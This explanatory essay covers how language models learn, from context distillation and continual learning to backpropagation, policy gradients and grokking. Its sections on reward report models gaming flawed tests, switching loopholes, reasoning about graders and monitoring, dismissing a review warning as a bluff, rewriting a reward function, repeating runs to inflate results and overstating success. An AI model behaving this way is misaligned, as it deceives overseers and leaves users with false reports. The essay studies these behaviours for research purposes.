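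Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) review the collection in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI lists about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42%, a computer can check the complete proof. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and his co-authors consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples, which a model might find by searching through many candidates.

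The best of them are very good, and one proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, while under the weaker version they only stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. The mathematician Tim Santens writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of this result as "complete science fiction".

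These theorems are new knowledge in that nobody had proved them before, so the model could not have memorised the proofs. It is harder to say whether the ideas in them are new. Roman Sauer, another contributor to the same collection, recognised his own favourite trick, which is to replace a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and the model used both the trick and that paper to solve two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. This is recombination, but Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and said that human mathematicians also rely on applying a few tricks again and again. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) credits the papers with "clever new ideas" and expects that mathematicians who understood them could do many new things with them.

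If recombining known methods does not count as new knowledge, then most published mathematics doesn't either. The October results could not have met Byrnes and Ord's higher standard, the creation of a new field, because OpenAI gave the model problems that were already precisely stated. The model also started each problem from its own prompt, so none of the 372 results could build on the others.

Leech and his co-authors very roughly estimate that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens of thinking. The upper figure is as much text as a new employee could read in six months of full-time work. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders know little about how the model was run. As with the Millennium Prize problem, the results count in favour of frozen models only if the weights stayed frozen during the work.

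### Inventing a training method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models did much worse. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. It asked them to invent a better way to train language models than SDPO, a strong technique published too recently for either model to know about. A model trained with SDPO teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

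On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But Sol's technique made training much slower, and at equal training time the part of the technique that followed the rules achieved 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen (2026), in the longer report of the same title, puts Fable 5 at 2%, so its technique effectively did nothing. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their results look better.

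Further tests complicate what looks like strong evidence that frozen models recombine ideas and do not invent them. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Models that fail even with the answer available have trouble carrying out research, whether or not they can come up with ideas. Byrnes could see this as a small version of the unfamiliar textbook, where having the information in context does not give a model the skill to use it. However, the experiments themselves may be the difficulty, since a training run takes hours and returns a noisy number, whereas a mathematician can check each step of a proof.

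The test also has only one problem. OpenAI's model made progress on about one in eleven mathematics problems, so it would have failed most single-problem tests.

### Turning a document into weights

Whether weight change adds anything calls for a different kind of study, in which the same information reaches a model through its context in one condition and through its weights in another. In context distillation, a student copy of a model learns to give, without a document, the same probabilities that a teacher copy gives with the document in its context. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

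KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for each possible next token and q is the student's. Suppose there are only two tokens. The teacher, which has read the document, gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. It falls to zero when the student answers as if it had read the document.

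This normally takes many gradient steps for every document. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to produce the weight change in one pass. The language model reads the document once, and the second network turns the resulting activations into a LoRA, a product of two thin matrices that is added to a weight matrix. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, a LoRA can have as few as 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The model then uses the LoRA to answer questions without the document in its input.

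On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, a small language model using the generated weights scored 82.5% as high as it did with the passage in context. The update took less than a second, while ordinary context distillation took more than 100 seconds and did worse. A version that trained directly on the test question took about 40 seconds. With longer documents, the model needed about 1 gigabyte of extra memory to answer from context and less than a tenth of that to answer from its weights.

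Plain context was therefore more accurate on SQuAD, while the weights took fewer resources to use afterwards. The weights were better when the document did not fit in the context window. Charakorn and colleagues hid a four-digit number in a long filler text. With the text in its context, the model could find the number in texts of up to about 8,000 tokens, the limit of its window, but its accuracy dropped sharply beyond that. With generated weights, it answered almost perfectly up to about 40,000 tokens. However, the test required remembering only one number, and a model with a longer context window would not have needed the generated weights.

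Later systems follow the same pattern. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a generator that clearly beats earlier ones but remains behind a model that can read the whole document. *Internalizer* (2026) extends the method to a model with 284 billion weights. After documents of up to 4,096 tokens were converted into weights, the model predicted 84.9% of their tokens correctly given only the preceding text, compared with about 63% without the conversion. Reproducing a text is also much easier than using it, and *Internalizer* names real tasks as the next step. The agent in *vSFT* (2026) comes closer to learning on the job, using generated weights to update itself repeatedly as a supervisor comments on its work.

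In all these systems, the knowledge comes from a model reading a document, which is in-context learning. The generator's own weights are frozen. It applies a learning rule it acquired in training, as Hochreiter and Younger's networks did, but it writes the result into another network's weights instead of its own activations.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses in-context learning to reduce forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model imitate an expert's answers word for word, which can pull it far from the way it normally writes. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer. A copy of the model with an expert's example in its context then assigns a probability to each token of that answer, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

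The copy with an example in its context is a good teacher. On a task that involves choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of problems without an example and all of them with one. With the example, it also stayed closer to the original model's behaviour than a model fine-tuned on the experts' answers did, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. This fits the formula for forgetting, in which the damage to an old task grows with the size of the error on the new one. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn, self-distillation preserved each skill while the model learned the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning the model lost earlier skills.

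They also tested new facts, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after the model's training. Some questions were direct, while others, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, depended on the articles without referring to them.

| How the model received the facts | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% |
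| Correct article in context | 91% | 100% |
| Weights: training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Weights: fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Weights: self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

In this test, good weight updates worked almost as well as putting the information in context, while poor ones were nearly useless. Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. The test favours context in one respect, because the experimenters always supplied the correct article, which a deployed system would have to find for itself. They did this because all the articles together, at about 200,000 tokens, exceeded the model's context window, though they would fit into that of a newer model such as Apertus 1.5.

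Self-distillation depends on in-context learning, the ability that Amodei emphasises. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, which learns poorly from context, but 4 percentage points better with 7 billion weights and 7 points better with 14 billion. If this trend continues, stronger in-context learning will make weight updates more useful, not less. However, some models copied too faithfully and began their answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

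These experiments show that weights can keep what a model learned from its context. They provide little evidence that weights can hold a skill that notes could not, because none of them tested whether models could learn the same skills from notes alone.

### Notes and weights on changing tasks

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* does include such groups. Its eight methods start from the same model with 8 billion weights and pass through a series of stages. Two do not change the weights. One rewrites the model's prompt and keeps the versions that score best, and the other maintains a playbook of written advice.

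In one series of tests, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. Rewriting the prompt raised the financial score by almost 40 percentage points, but after the biology stage the score fell nearly to its starting level. Forgetting can therefore happen without any weight change, because new instructions replace old ones. Self-distillation, which changes the weights, was the only method that finished at or above the starting score in all three subjects. This result favours changing the weights, though a system that saved separate notes for each subject might have avoided the forgetting.

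Another series of tests used facts that changed in Wikipedia from month to month and facts that stayed the same. At first, learning new facts seemed to come at the expense of old ones. Self-distillation roughly halved the model's score on the unchanged facts, from 0.30 to 0.15. With the rewritten prompts, the model learned the most new facts but also did worse on old ones. A revised version of the benchmark removed edits that only changed formatting or wording, and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. The trade-off then mostly disappeared. With self-distillation, the model now kept the old facts but did not learn the new ones. Reinforcement learning raised the score on changed facts from 0.17 to about 0.22 by the last stage, without much harm to the unchanged facts.

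The self-distillation in this benchmark uses the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher and, unlike Shenfeld's, doesn't put an expert example in the teacher's context. Such a teacher limits how much the student changes and can't provide new information, so the student's failure to learn new facts is weak evidence about Shenfeld's method.

The model also had to predict from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise, taking the years 2015 to 2020 in order. Self-distillation did best on years the model had not yet reached, reaching about 62% accuracy, while the prompt-based methods got worse. But by the end of the series the only such year was 2020, with 50 reports. The standard error for a sample that small is about 7 percentage points, so 62% could easily be luck.

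In the most realistic tasks, models worked through chains of steps in an email program, where each step depended on the one before. A playbook raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning raised it from zero to 40%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the playbook was tested on a model with 32 billion weights and fine-tuning on one with 8 billion. The fine-tuned model also learned from a stronger model's successful attempts. Both methods did badly on ten-step chains.

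### An experiment that would separate the views

None of these studies follows a model through a long period of learning in which later ideas depend on earlier ones. A decisive experiment would start with two copies of a strong model and a field that their pretraining did not cover. Researchers could invent the field, for example by simulating a world with its own physics and chemistry. The material should be much longer than the context window, perhaps 20 million tokens for a model with a window of one million.

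Both copies would do the same experiments and problems and receive the same feedback. One, with frozen weights, would keep notes and could search everything it had read and written. The other would have the same tools but would also train its weights on its experience, perhaps every night. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods by when a system changes, where it stores what it gains and what drives the update. The two copies should differ only in where they store what they gain. To keep the comparison fair, the copy with frozen weights should be able to use as much computing power to reread and reorganise its notes as the other uses to train.

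The most informative measure would be how much earlier learning helps with later material. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* defines this as forward transfer:

FWT = 1/(K − 1) × Σ (Rₖ₋₁,ₖ − R₀,ₖ)

The sum runs from the second of the K stages to the last. Rₖ₋₁,ₖ is the model's score on stage k just before studying it, and R₀,ₖ is the original model's score on that stage. If a model scores 40% on stage 10 before reaching it, and the original model scores 10%, studying the first nine stages has added 30 points. Researchers should also retest old stages and general abilities to detect forgetting, and ask both copies to propose and test new theories of the invented world.

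Byrnes's view predicts that the copy with frozen weights will do well early on and then level off, because each new idea requires fluency in more of the earlier ones. Amodei's view allows that changing the weights may help somewhat, but predicts that notes and a long context will provide most of the gains. To check whether the knowledge is in the weights or the notes, researchers could give the trained copy's notes to a fresh model. If the fresh model did equally well, the weight updates would have added nothing beyond what was in the notes.

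Some outcomes would be more informative than others. If the copy with frozen weights kept improving through every stage and developed sound theories of its own, Byrnes would be wrong about something central. If both copies levelled off, forgetting or loss of plasticity might have held back the trained one, and Byrnes already doubts that language models can learn well by gradient descent on their own data. Researchers would therefore need to try several ways of updating the weights before concluding that weight change doesn't help. A large laboratory could probably afford the experiment, since 20 million tokens is at the top of the range that Leech and his co-authors estimate for one of the October proofs.

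## How feedback changes what a network does

Both copies in such an experiment would start from weights that training on feedback had already set. Feedback applies only to a network's outputs, but most of the weights are further back and affect the output through many other units. Training examples don't specify what those units should compute, so the training procedure has to calculate how each one contributed to the error.

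### Backpropagation

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) showed how gradient descent can train hidden units, whose values aren't set by the input or the target. Their method, backpropagation, finds the slope of the loss for every weight by working backwards from the output. They noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants of it.

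A network with one input, two hidden units (A and B) and one output is enough to show how the procedure works. Each hidden unit outputs its total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights from the input are 0.5 to A and 1 to B, and the weights to the output are 3 from A and −1 from B. The input and the target are both 2.

In the forward pass, A computes 0.5 × 2 = 1 and B computes 1 × 2 = 2. The output is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, which is 1 too low. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and the target, so it equals 0.5, and its slope with respect to the output is 1 − 2 = −1.

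The backward pass starts from that −1. Each weight leading to the output multiplies a hidden unit's activation, so its slope is the error times that activation. The slope is −1 × 1 = −1 for A's weight and −1 × 2 = −2 for B's.

The next step is to calculate how the loss changes with each hidden unit's activation. A affects the output through a weight of 3, so its slope is −1 × 3 = −3. B acts through a weight of −1, so its slope is −1 × −1 = 1. The loss would therefore fall if A's activation rose or B's fell. Hidden units have no targets, so these two slopes are used instead. Multiplying each by the input gives the slopes for the weights leading into A and B, which are −3 × 2 = −6 and 1 × 2 = 2.

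Gradient descent then changes all four weights at once. With a step size of 0.01, the result is:

| Weight | Before | Slope of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | 0.5 | −6 | 0.56 |
| Input to B | 1 | 2 | 0.98 |
| A to output | 3 | −1 | 3.01 |
| B to output | −1 | −2 | −0.98 |

The output rises from 1 to about 1.45, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.15. The weight into A changes most because A has the strongest connection to the output.

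In a deeper network, the same calculation continues layer by layer. If a unit feeds several others, the calculation adds up the error signals that come back from each of them. One backward pass produces every slope, with roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. Each slope could also be estimated separately by nudging one weight, running the network again and measuring the change in the loss. Doing this for every weight in the largest K2-Horizon model would take 379 billion runs for a single update.

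Rumelhart and colleagues also showed that hidden units can learn features that the input does not specify. They made up two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to activate the unit for the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated nationality or age. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one hidden unit mainly distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

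The network also got the four remaining facts right. Four facts are a small test, but the hidden units explain the success. They represented a structure that both families share, so the network could apply what it learned about one family to the other. The feedback concerned only the names of relatives, but the network learned to represent concepts like "generation" because they reduced the error.

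### A target for every token or a score for the whole attempt

Text prediction gives backpropagation a great deal to work with. A language model computes a score z for each token that might come next, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is p − 1 for the token that came next and p for every other token, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third is right. Gradient descent raises the third token's score by 0.8 times the step size and lowers the other two by 0.5 and 0.3 times the step size. The model learns which token was right even though it would seldom have chosen it. A document of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 such corrections.

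In reinforcement learning, the score may arrive only once, after the model has written hundreds or thousands of tokens. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives the standard formula for how much credit an action at time t receives, which is its return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Each r is a reward, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that discounts later rewards. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an attempt, so if γ is 1, every token has the same return. When a long solution passes its tests, training reinforces the steps that solved the problem, the detours that didn't help and the writing of the final answer alike. Useful steps become more likely relative to the others only over many attempts, because they appear more often in successful ones.

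A pass-or-fail score also carries little information. It provides one bit if the model succeeds half the time, about 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds 1% of the time, and none if the model never succeeds.

### The policy-gradient update

A score also leaves out what the model should have done instead. The policy-gradient method gets around this by using the model's own choices. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability p(a), and its expected reward is

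J = Σ p(a) R(a)

where R(a) is the reward for action a. Changing a weight w changes the probabilities, so the slope of J is Σ R(a) × dp(a)/dw. The slope of ln p is the slope of p divided by p, which allows the sum to take another form:

dJ/dw = Σ p(a) × R(a) × d ln p(a)/dw

Each term now begins with p(a), so the whole sum is an average over actions drawn from the policy itself. Training can therefore estimate it by letting the model act, observing the reward and making the change

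Δw = step size × R(a) × d ln p(a)/dw

Backpropagation computes the last factor. The method works regardless of how the score was produced, so the grader can be a person, a set of tests or another model.

Take a policy with two actions, left and right, whose scores both start at 0, so each has a probability of 0.5. The model samples left and receives a reward of 1. The slope of ln p(left) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for left's score and −0.5 for right's. With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the new probability of left is

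exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.73

If the model samples left again and receives another reward of 1, the probability rises to about 0.82. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing.

In this basic version, if "right" also earns a reward of 1, whichever action the model happens to sample first becomes more likely, even though both are equally good. Developers therefore usually subtract an average reward. If one of four attempts at a problem succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt counts as 0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all four succeed, each counts as 0, which is why Microsoft AI dropped problems that its model nearly always solved.

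Reinforcement learning can reinforce an action only if the model tries it. Suppose the only rewarded action has a probability p of 0.001. The chance that the model tries it at least once in 100 attempts is less than 10%. If the same action were the next token in a text prediction task, every example would push its score up by 1 − p, or 0.999. In reinforcement learning, that push happens only when the model samples the action, so the average push is p × (1 − p), or about 0.001. For any probability p, reinforcement learning is slower by a factor of 1/p.

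There are two ways for untried behaviour to become more likely anyway. Penalising one action spreads its probability over the others, but the likeliest alternatives gain most and nothing singles out the best. More importantly, actions share weights, so reinforcing one can make similar ones more likely, and the model may then try those. A long series of such steps can end far from where it began. (Whether the result is a new ability or better use of an old one is a separate dispute.)

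Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that a model tries, and this also limits bad behaviour. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), many current models probably don't learn certain kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them during training.

### When two lessons fit the same feedback

Even plentiful and accurate feedback may not settle what a network learns. Suppose a network has to produce a 1 whenever two cues are present, and the cues always appear together. The weak cue enters as the number 1 and the strong cue as the number 3. The output is

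y = w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 3

Both weights start at 0, so the first output is 0 and the error is −1. The slopes are −1 × 1 = −1 for the weak cue and −1 × 3 = −3 for the strong one. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.1 and 0.3, and the output is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. The loss is now zero, so training is over. Smaller steps would take longer but reach the same weights, because the slopes always have a ratio of 1 to 3.

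If the cues later appear separately, the strong cue alone produces 0.9 and the weak cue alone only 0.1. Designers who wanted the network to respond to the strong cue would be fairly satisfied. If they wanted it to respond to the weak cue, the network has learned almost entirely the wrong thing, and no measurement on the training examples could have revealed it. Weights of 1 and 0 would have fitted those examples equally well, as would 0 and ⅓. Gradient descent reached 0.1 and 0.3 because, of all the weights that fit the examples, they are the closest to where it started.

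The effect of feedback therefore depends on the network's starting weights. If earlier training had left the weights at 0.8 and 0, the first output would be 0.8 and the error −0.2. The same step would bring the weights to 0.82 and 0.06. The weak cue alone would then produce 0.82 and the strong cue 0.18. The feedback is the same as before, but this network responds mostly to the cue its designers intended. Pretraining could help in the same way if it gives a model a good grasp of the intended idea before anyone rewards it.

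Designers can also add examples that separate the cues. If they add one where the strong cue appears alone and the target is 0, enough training would drive the strong cue's weight to 0 and the other cue's weight to 1. But they first have to notice that there are two cues, which is hard with a language model because its input contains an enormous number of features that might correlate with success.

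### The argument that reward does not become a goal

Reward is one of the things that always accompany success, but a network trained with it need not aim for reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejected the common description of reinforcement learning as producing agents that want reward in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner's claim covers policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a learned model of the world. In computing Δw, the training software multiplies the reward by a slope, and the resulting update strengthens whatever computation led to the action. The network need not represent the reward for this to happen.

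Turner imagines a person training a robot by pressing a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each reward strengthens the computations that came before it, which concern trash. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. It could press the button itself, but it bases its decisions on what happens to trash, and pressing the button puts no trash away. It might even avoid the button, because rewarding itself for pressing would make it neglect trash.

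Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a network that seeks reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. This is the two-cue problem with more cues. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly care about other things.

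Some theorems guarantee that certain reinforcement learning methods end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything often enough. Turner points out that if this assumption held for people, their own learning would force them to become drug addicts.

Turner's argument is restricted to policy-gradient methods, which are widely used for language models, and it may not hold for other systems that learn from reward. The deep Q-network, for example, estimates the future score for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, so its programmers have built the pursuit of reward into how it chooses. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a broader objection from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

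### The case that some models come to pursue it

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Turner that a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world can earn a high score by trying to complete the task or by choosing actions it expects to lead to reward. The second approach will tend to do better, he argued, so training should gradually favour it. This depends on the two approaches earning different scores during training. If the grader sometimes accepts bad work or rejects good work, a model that predicts the grader will outscore one that only does the task.

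The two-cue network shows how much the frequency of such cases matters. Let one cue mean "the task is done" and the other "the grader will accept this", both with strength 1, and let the target be 1 whenever the grader accepts. In 99 of every 100 examples, both cues are present. In the remaining one, the work is bad but the grader accepts it anyway. Starting from zero, with a step size of 0.1 and slopes averaged over all the examples, both weights reach about 0.5 within roughly twenty steps. After that, the weight on "the task is done" halves only about every 1,400 steps. With enough training, the network relies entirely on the cue that the grader will accept, which is consistent with Christiano's argument, but for a long time it relies on both cues, and real training might stop at any point along the way.

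*Physics of RL* (2026) considers how the variety of training tasks affects whether a model learns to reason about reward. A model can earn full reward without any concept of reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every situation. But a habit of working out what the grader will reward can help on every kind of task, unlike a trick that works on only one. In the essay's mathematical model, each attempt either includes reasoning about reward or does not, and each style improves with practice. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills, it becomes dominant once the tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this requires. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, and the essay presents it as a hypothesis to test in experiments.

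The best evidence that something like this happens comes from o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. As training went on, the model's written reasoning increasingly referred to graders, rewards and monitoring that the task had not mentioned. In one test of whether a model would falsify logs, these references became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

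A related experiment gave the model instructions and a conflicting hint about which answer would be rewarded. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) reports that a late version of o3 followed the hint more often than an early one did. The increase appeared when the hint referred to a "score" or "grade", but not when it referred to a "cost" or "loss", a difference that a fixed habit of copying hints would not explain. The late version also decoded a hint written in a notoriously unreadable programming language.

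A model can reason about reward without valuing it above everything else. OpenAI reports that successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training tasks in this period. The model's reasoning about the hints was also so convoluted that it is hard to tell what the model was trying to achieve. It sometimes argued that a warning of human review was a bluff, and often tried to guess what the people behind the test really wanted. Discussing the toy environment, one of the researchers concludes that the right interpretation of the late version is "we can't tell what it is".

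### Cheating on tests

Evidence about cheating is easier to collect, though its bearing on the dispute is less clear. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and rewarded them only for passing a flawed set of tests. A program could fool the tests, for example, by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. At intervals during training, the researchers asked the models whether a program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong program might get through. The models got better at answering these questions in roughly that order, and they did so before they cheated often.

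Early in training, the model actually sorted the list it was given. By step 40, it responded to the same problem by returning the object that equals anything, and judged this correct. By step 140, it acknowledged that the trick did not sort the list, and submitted it because it would pass the tests. When Beigi and colleagues blocked some loopholes, models switched to others that still earned rewards. Weakening the activation patterns associated with the three abilities reduced cheating while mostly preserving programming skill. These results suggest that the models had learned something more flexible than a few tricks, though the training had rewarded this kind of cheating.

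Not every model learns to cheat so readily. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning on about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit produced less cheating than the researchers had expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. As with the two cues, what a model learns seems to depend on what it was like before the training.

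In a later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that cheating on tests does not contradict the 2022 essay, because finding an unintended way to pass a test is different from trying to raise the reward number for its own sake. When Anthropic tried to lead Claude gradually to rewrite its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner has nonetheless become less confident, because the original essay assumed that a system would acquire its main goals before it knew anything about reward. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already reason about it, and training can then reinforce that reasoning.

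A comment on Turner's later essay describes an intermediate possibility, that models like o3 try to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what the reward measures than to what people intended. Such a model might tamper with the code that tests its work but leave the reward number alone. This possibility fits the evidence better than either extreme. An instruction, a set of tests and a score come between a designer's intention and a weight update, and a trained model could end up aiming at any of them, or at different ones in different settings.

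### What each view predicts

These possibilities can produce identical behavior in training and very different behavior afterwards. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Turner thinks the trash robot would usually choose the task, and would keep putting trash away after someone disconnected the button. A reward-seeking robot would choose the reward, and if the button were disconnected, its behavior would depend on whether it thought a reward might still arrive.

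The views also differ on what a model does when it learns that its grader has changed. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) separates "reward-instilled reflexes", which persist after the reason for them has gone, from "flexible reward-pursuit". The essay's author finds that current models keep annoying habits, such as making work look more successful than it is, even when the user makes clear that they don't want this. A model pursuing that user's approval would stop. One of the researchers behind the study of o3's reasoning objected that experiments show models adapting to what they believe the grader wants. The author accepts this but argues that everyday use brings out reflexes more often than reward-pursuit.

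Redwood Research suggests a more direct check, in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward on an isolated computer and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept, even if it knows that developers may then not release it, while a model that mainly cares about the task has no reason to. But the model may not believe the offer, and developers who train it to decline may only teach it to distrust them.

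## Whether feedback builds general procedures or collections of shortcuts

Many different sets of weights can fit the same training examples, as the two-cue network showed. This affects a network's abilities as much as its goals, because only some of those sets will work far beyond the examples. Yet training on particular examples often produces broad ability. One explanation is that varied tasks and limited capacity push a network towards procedures it can reuse. Another is that the network accumulates partial rules, each right for some kind of example, until they cover so many cases that together they look like a general procedure.

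### Why reuse might win

A network that stored the sum of every ordered pair of numbers from 0 to 999 would need a million entries, whereas adding digit by digit takes only the 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. The procedure also works for pairs the network has never seen, and the network can reuse it for prices, dates and page numbers. A network that has to do many things with a fixed number of weights may have room only for short programs like this one, even though gradient descent does not search for them.

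In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give a more abstract argument. They prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned how its environment works, however it is built or trained. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent always sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

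By the theorem, anyone could then work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7. A robot knows this probability, and an investigator wants to learn it from the robot's choices. The investigator gives the robot a goal with two branches, and the robot commits to one with its first step. If it steps left, the door must open at most k times in the next ten pushes, and if it steps right, more than k times. With k = 6, the left branch succeeds only 35% of the time, so a perfect robot steps right. With k = 7, the left branch succeeds 62% of the time, so it steps left. The investigator can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.7.

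Longer goals give finer estimates. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 51 and at most 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. An agent that does only half as well as possible would need a depth of 10,001 to get the same 0.01 bound. Even an unreliable agent must therefore have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. However, Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of agents that optimize only for the next step need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

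The assumptions are strict, but the result seems to survive some violations. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, yet the recovered transition probabilities were close to the true ones on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or cannot see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. This includes the case where every state looks the same to the agent. The best agent then moves at random after its first step and may reach its goal without knowing it. It still has to know the transition probabilities to choose the better branch, because the goal refers to the true states. If goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it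 would not need to know the underlying world.

The theorem does not settle whether networks learn procedures or shortcuts. It assumes an agent that already succeeds at all these goals, and does not show that training will produce one. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous look-up table like Block's would satisfy the theorem if its entries were right. The theorem shows that general competence requires information about the environment, but that information could be one compact procedure or millions of separate rules.

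### A network that adds by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest case of training producing a procedure. It analysed a tiny transformer trained to add on a clock with 113 hours. (On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 is 2.) The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking."

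The network had learned to add by turning around a circle, which is easiest to follow on the 12-hour clock:

1. It converts each number into an angle, which it stores as a cosine and a sine. For 8 the angle is 240 degrees and for 6 it is 180.
2. It adds the angles, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar one for the sine. Here cos(x + y) = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.
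3. It gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer scores 1, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

On a single circle with 113 positions, neighbouring answers are only about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next one 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by using several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers. The largest angle among its five main circles is 166 degrees, which gives a neighbouring answer a score of −0.97. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and its neighbour about −2.

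Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing the five main circles reduced accuracy to chance, while removing everything at other speeds slightly improved performance.

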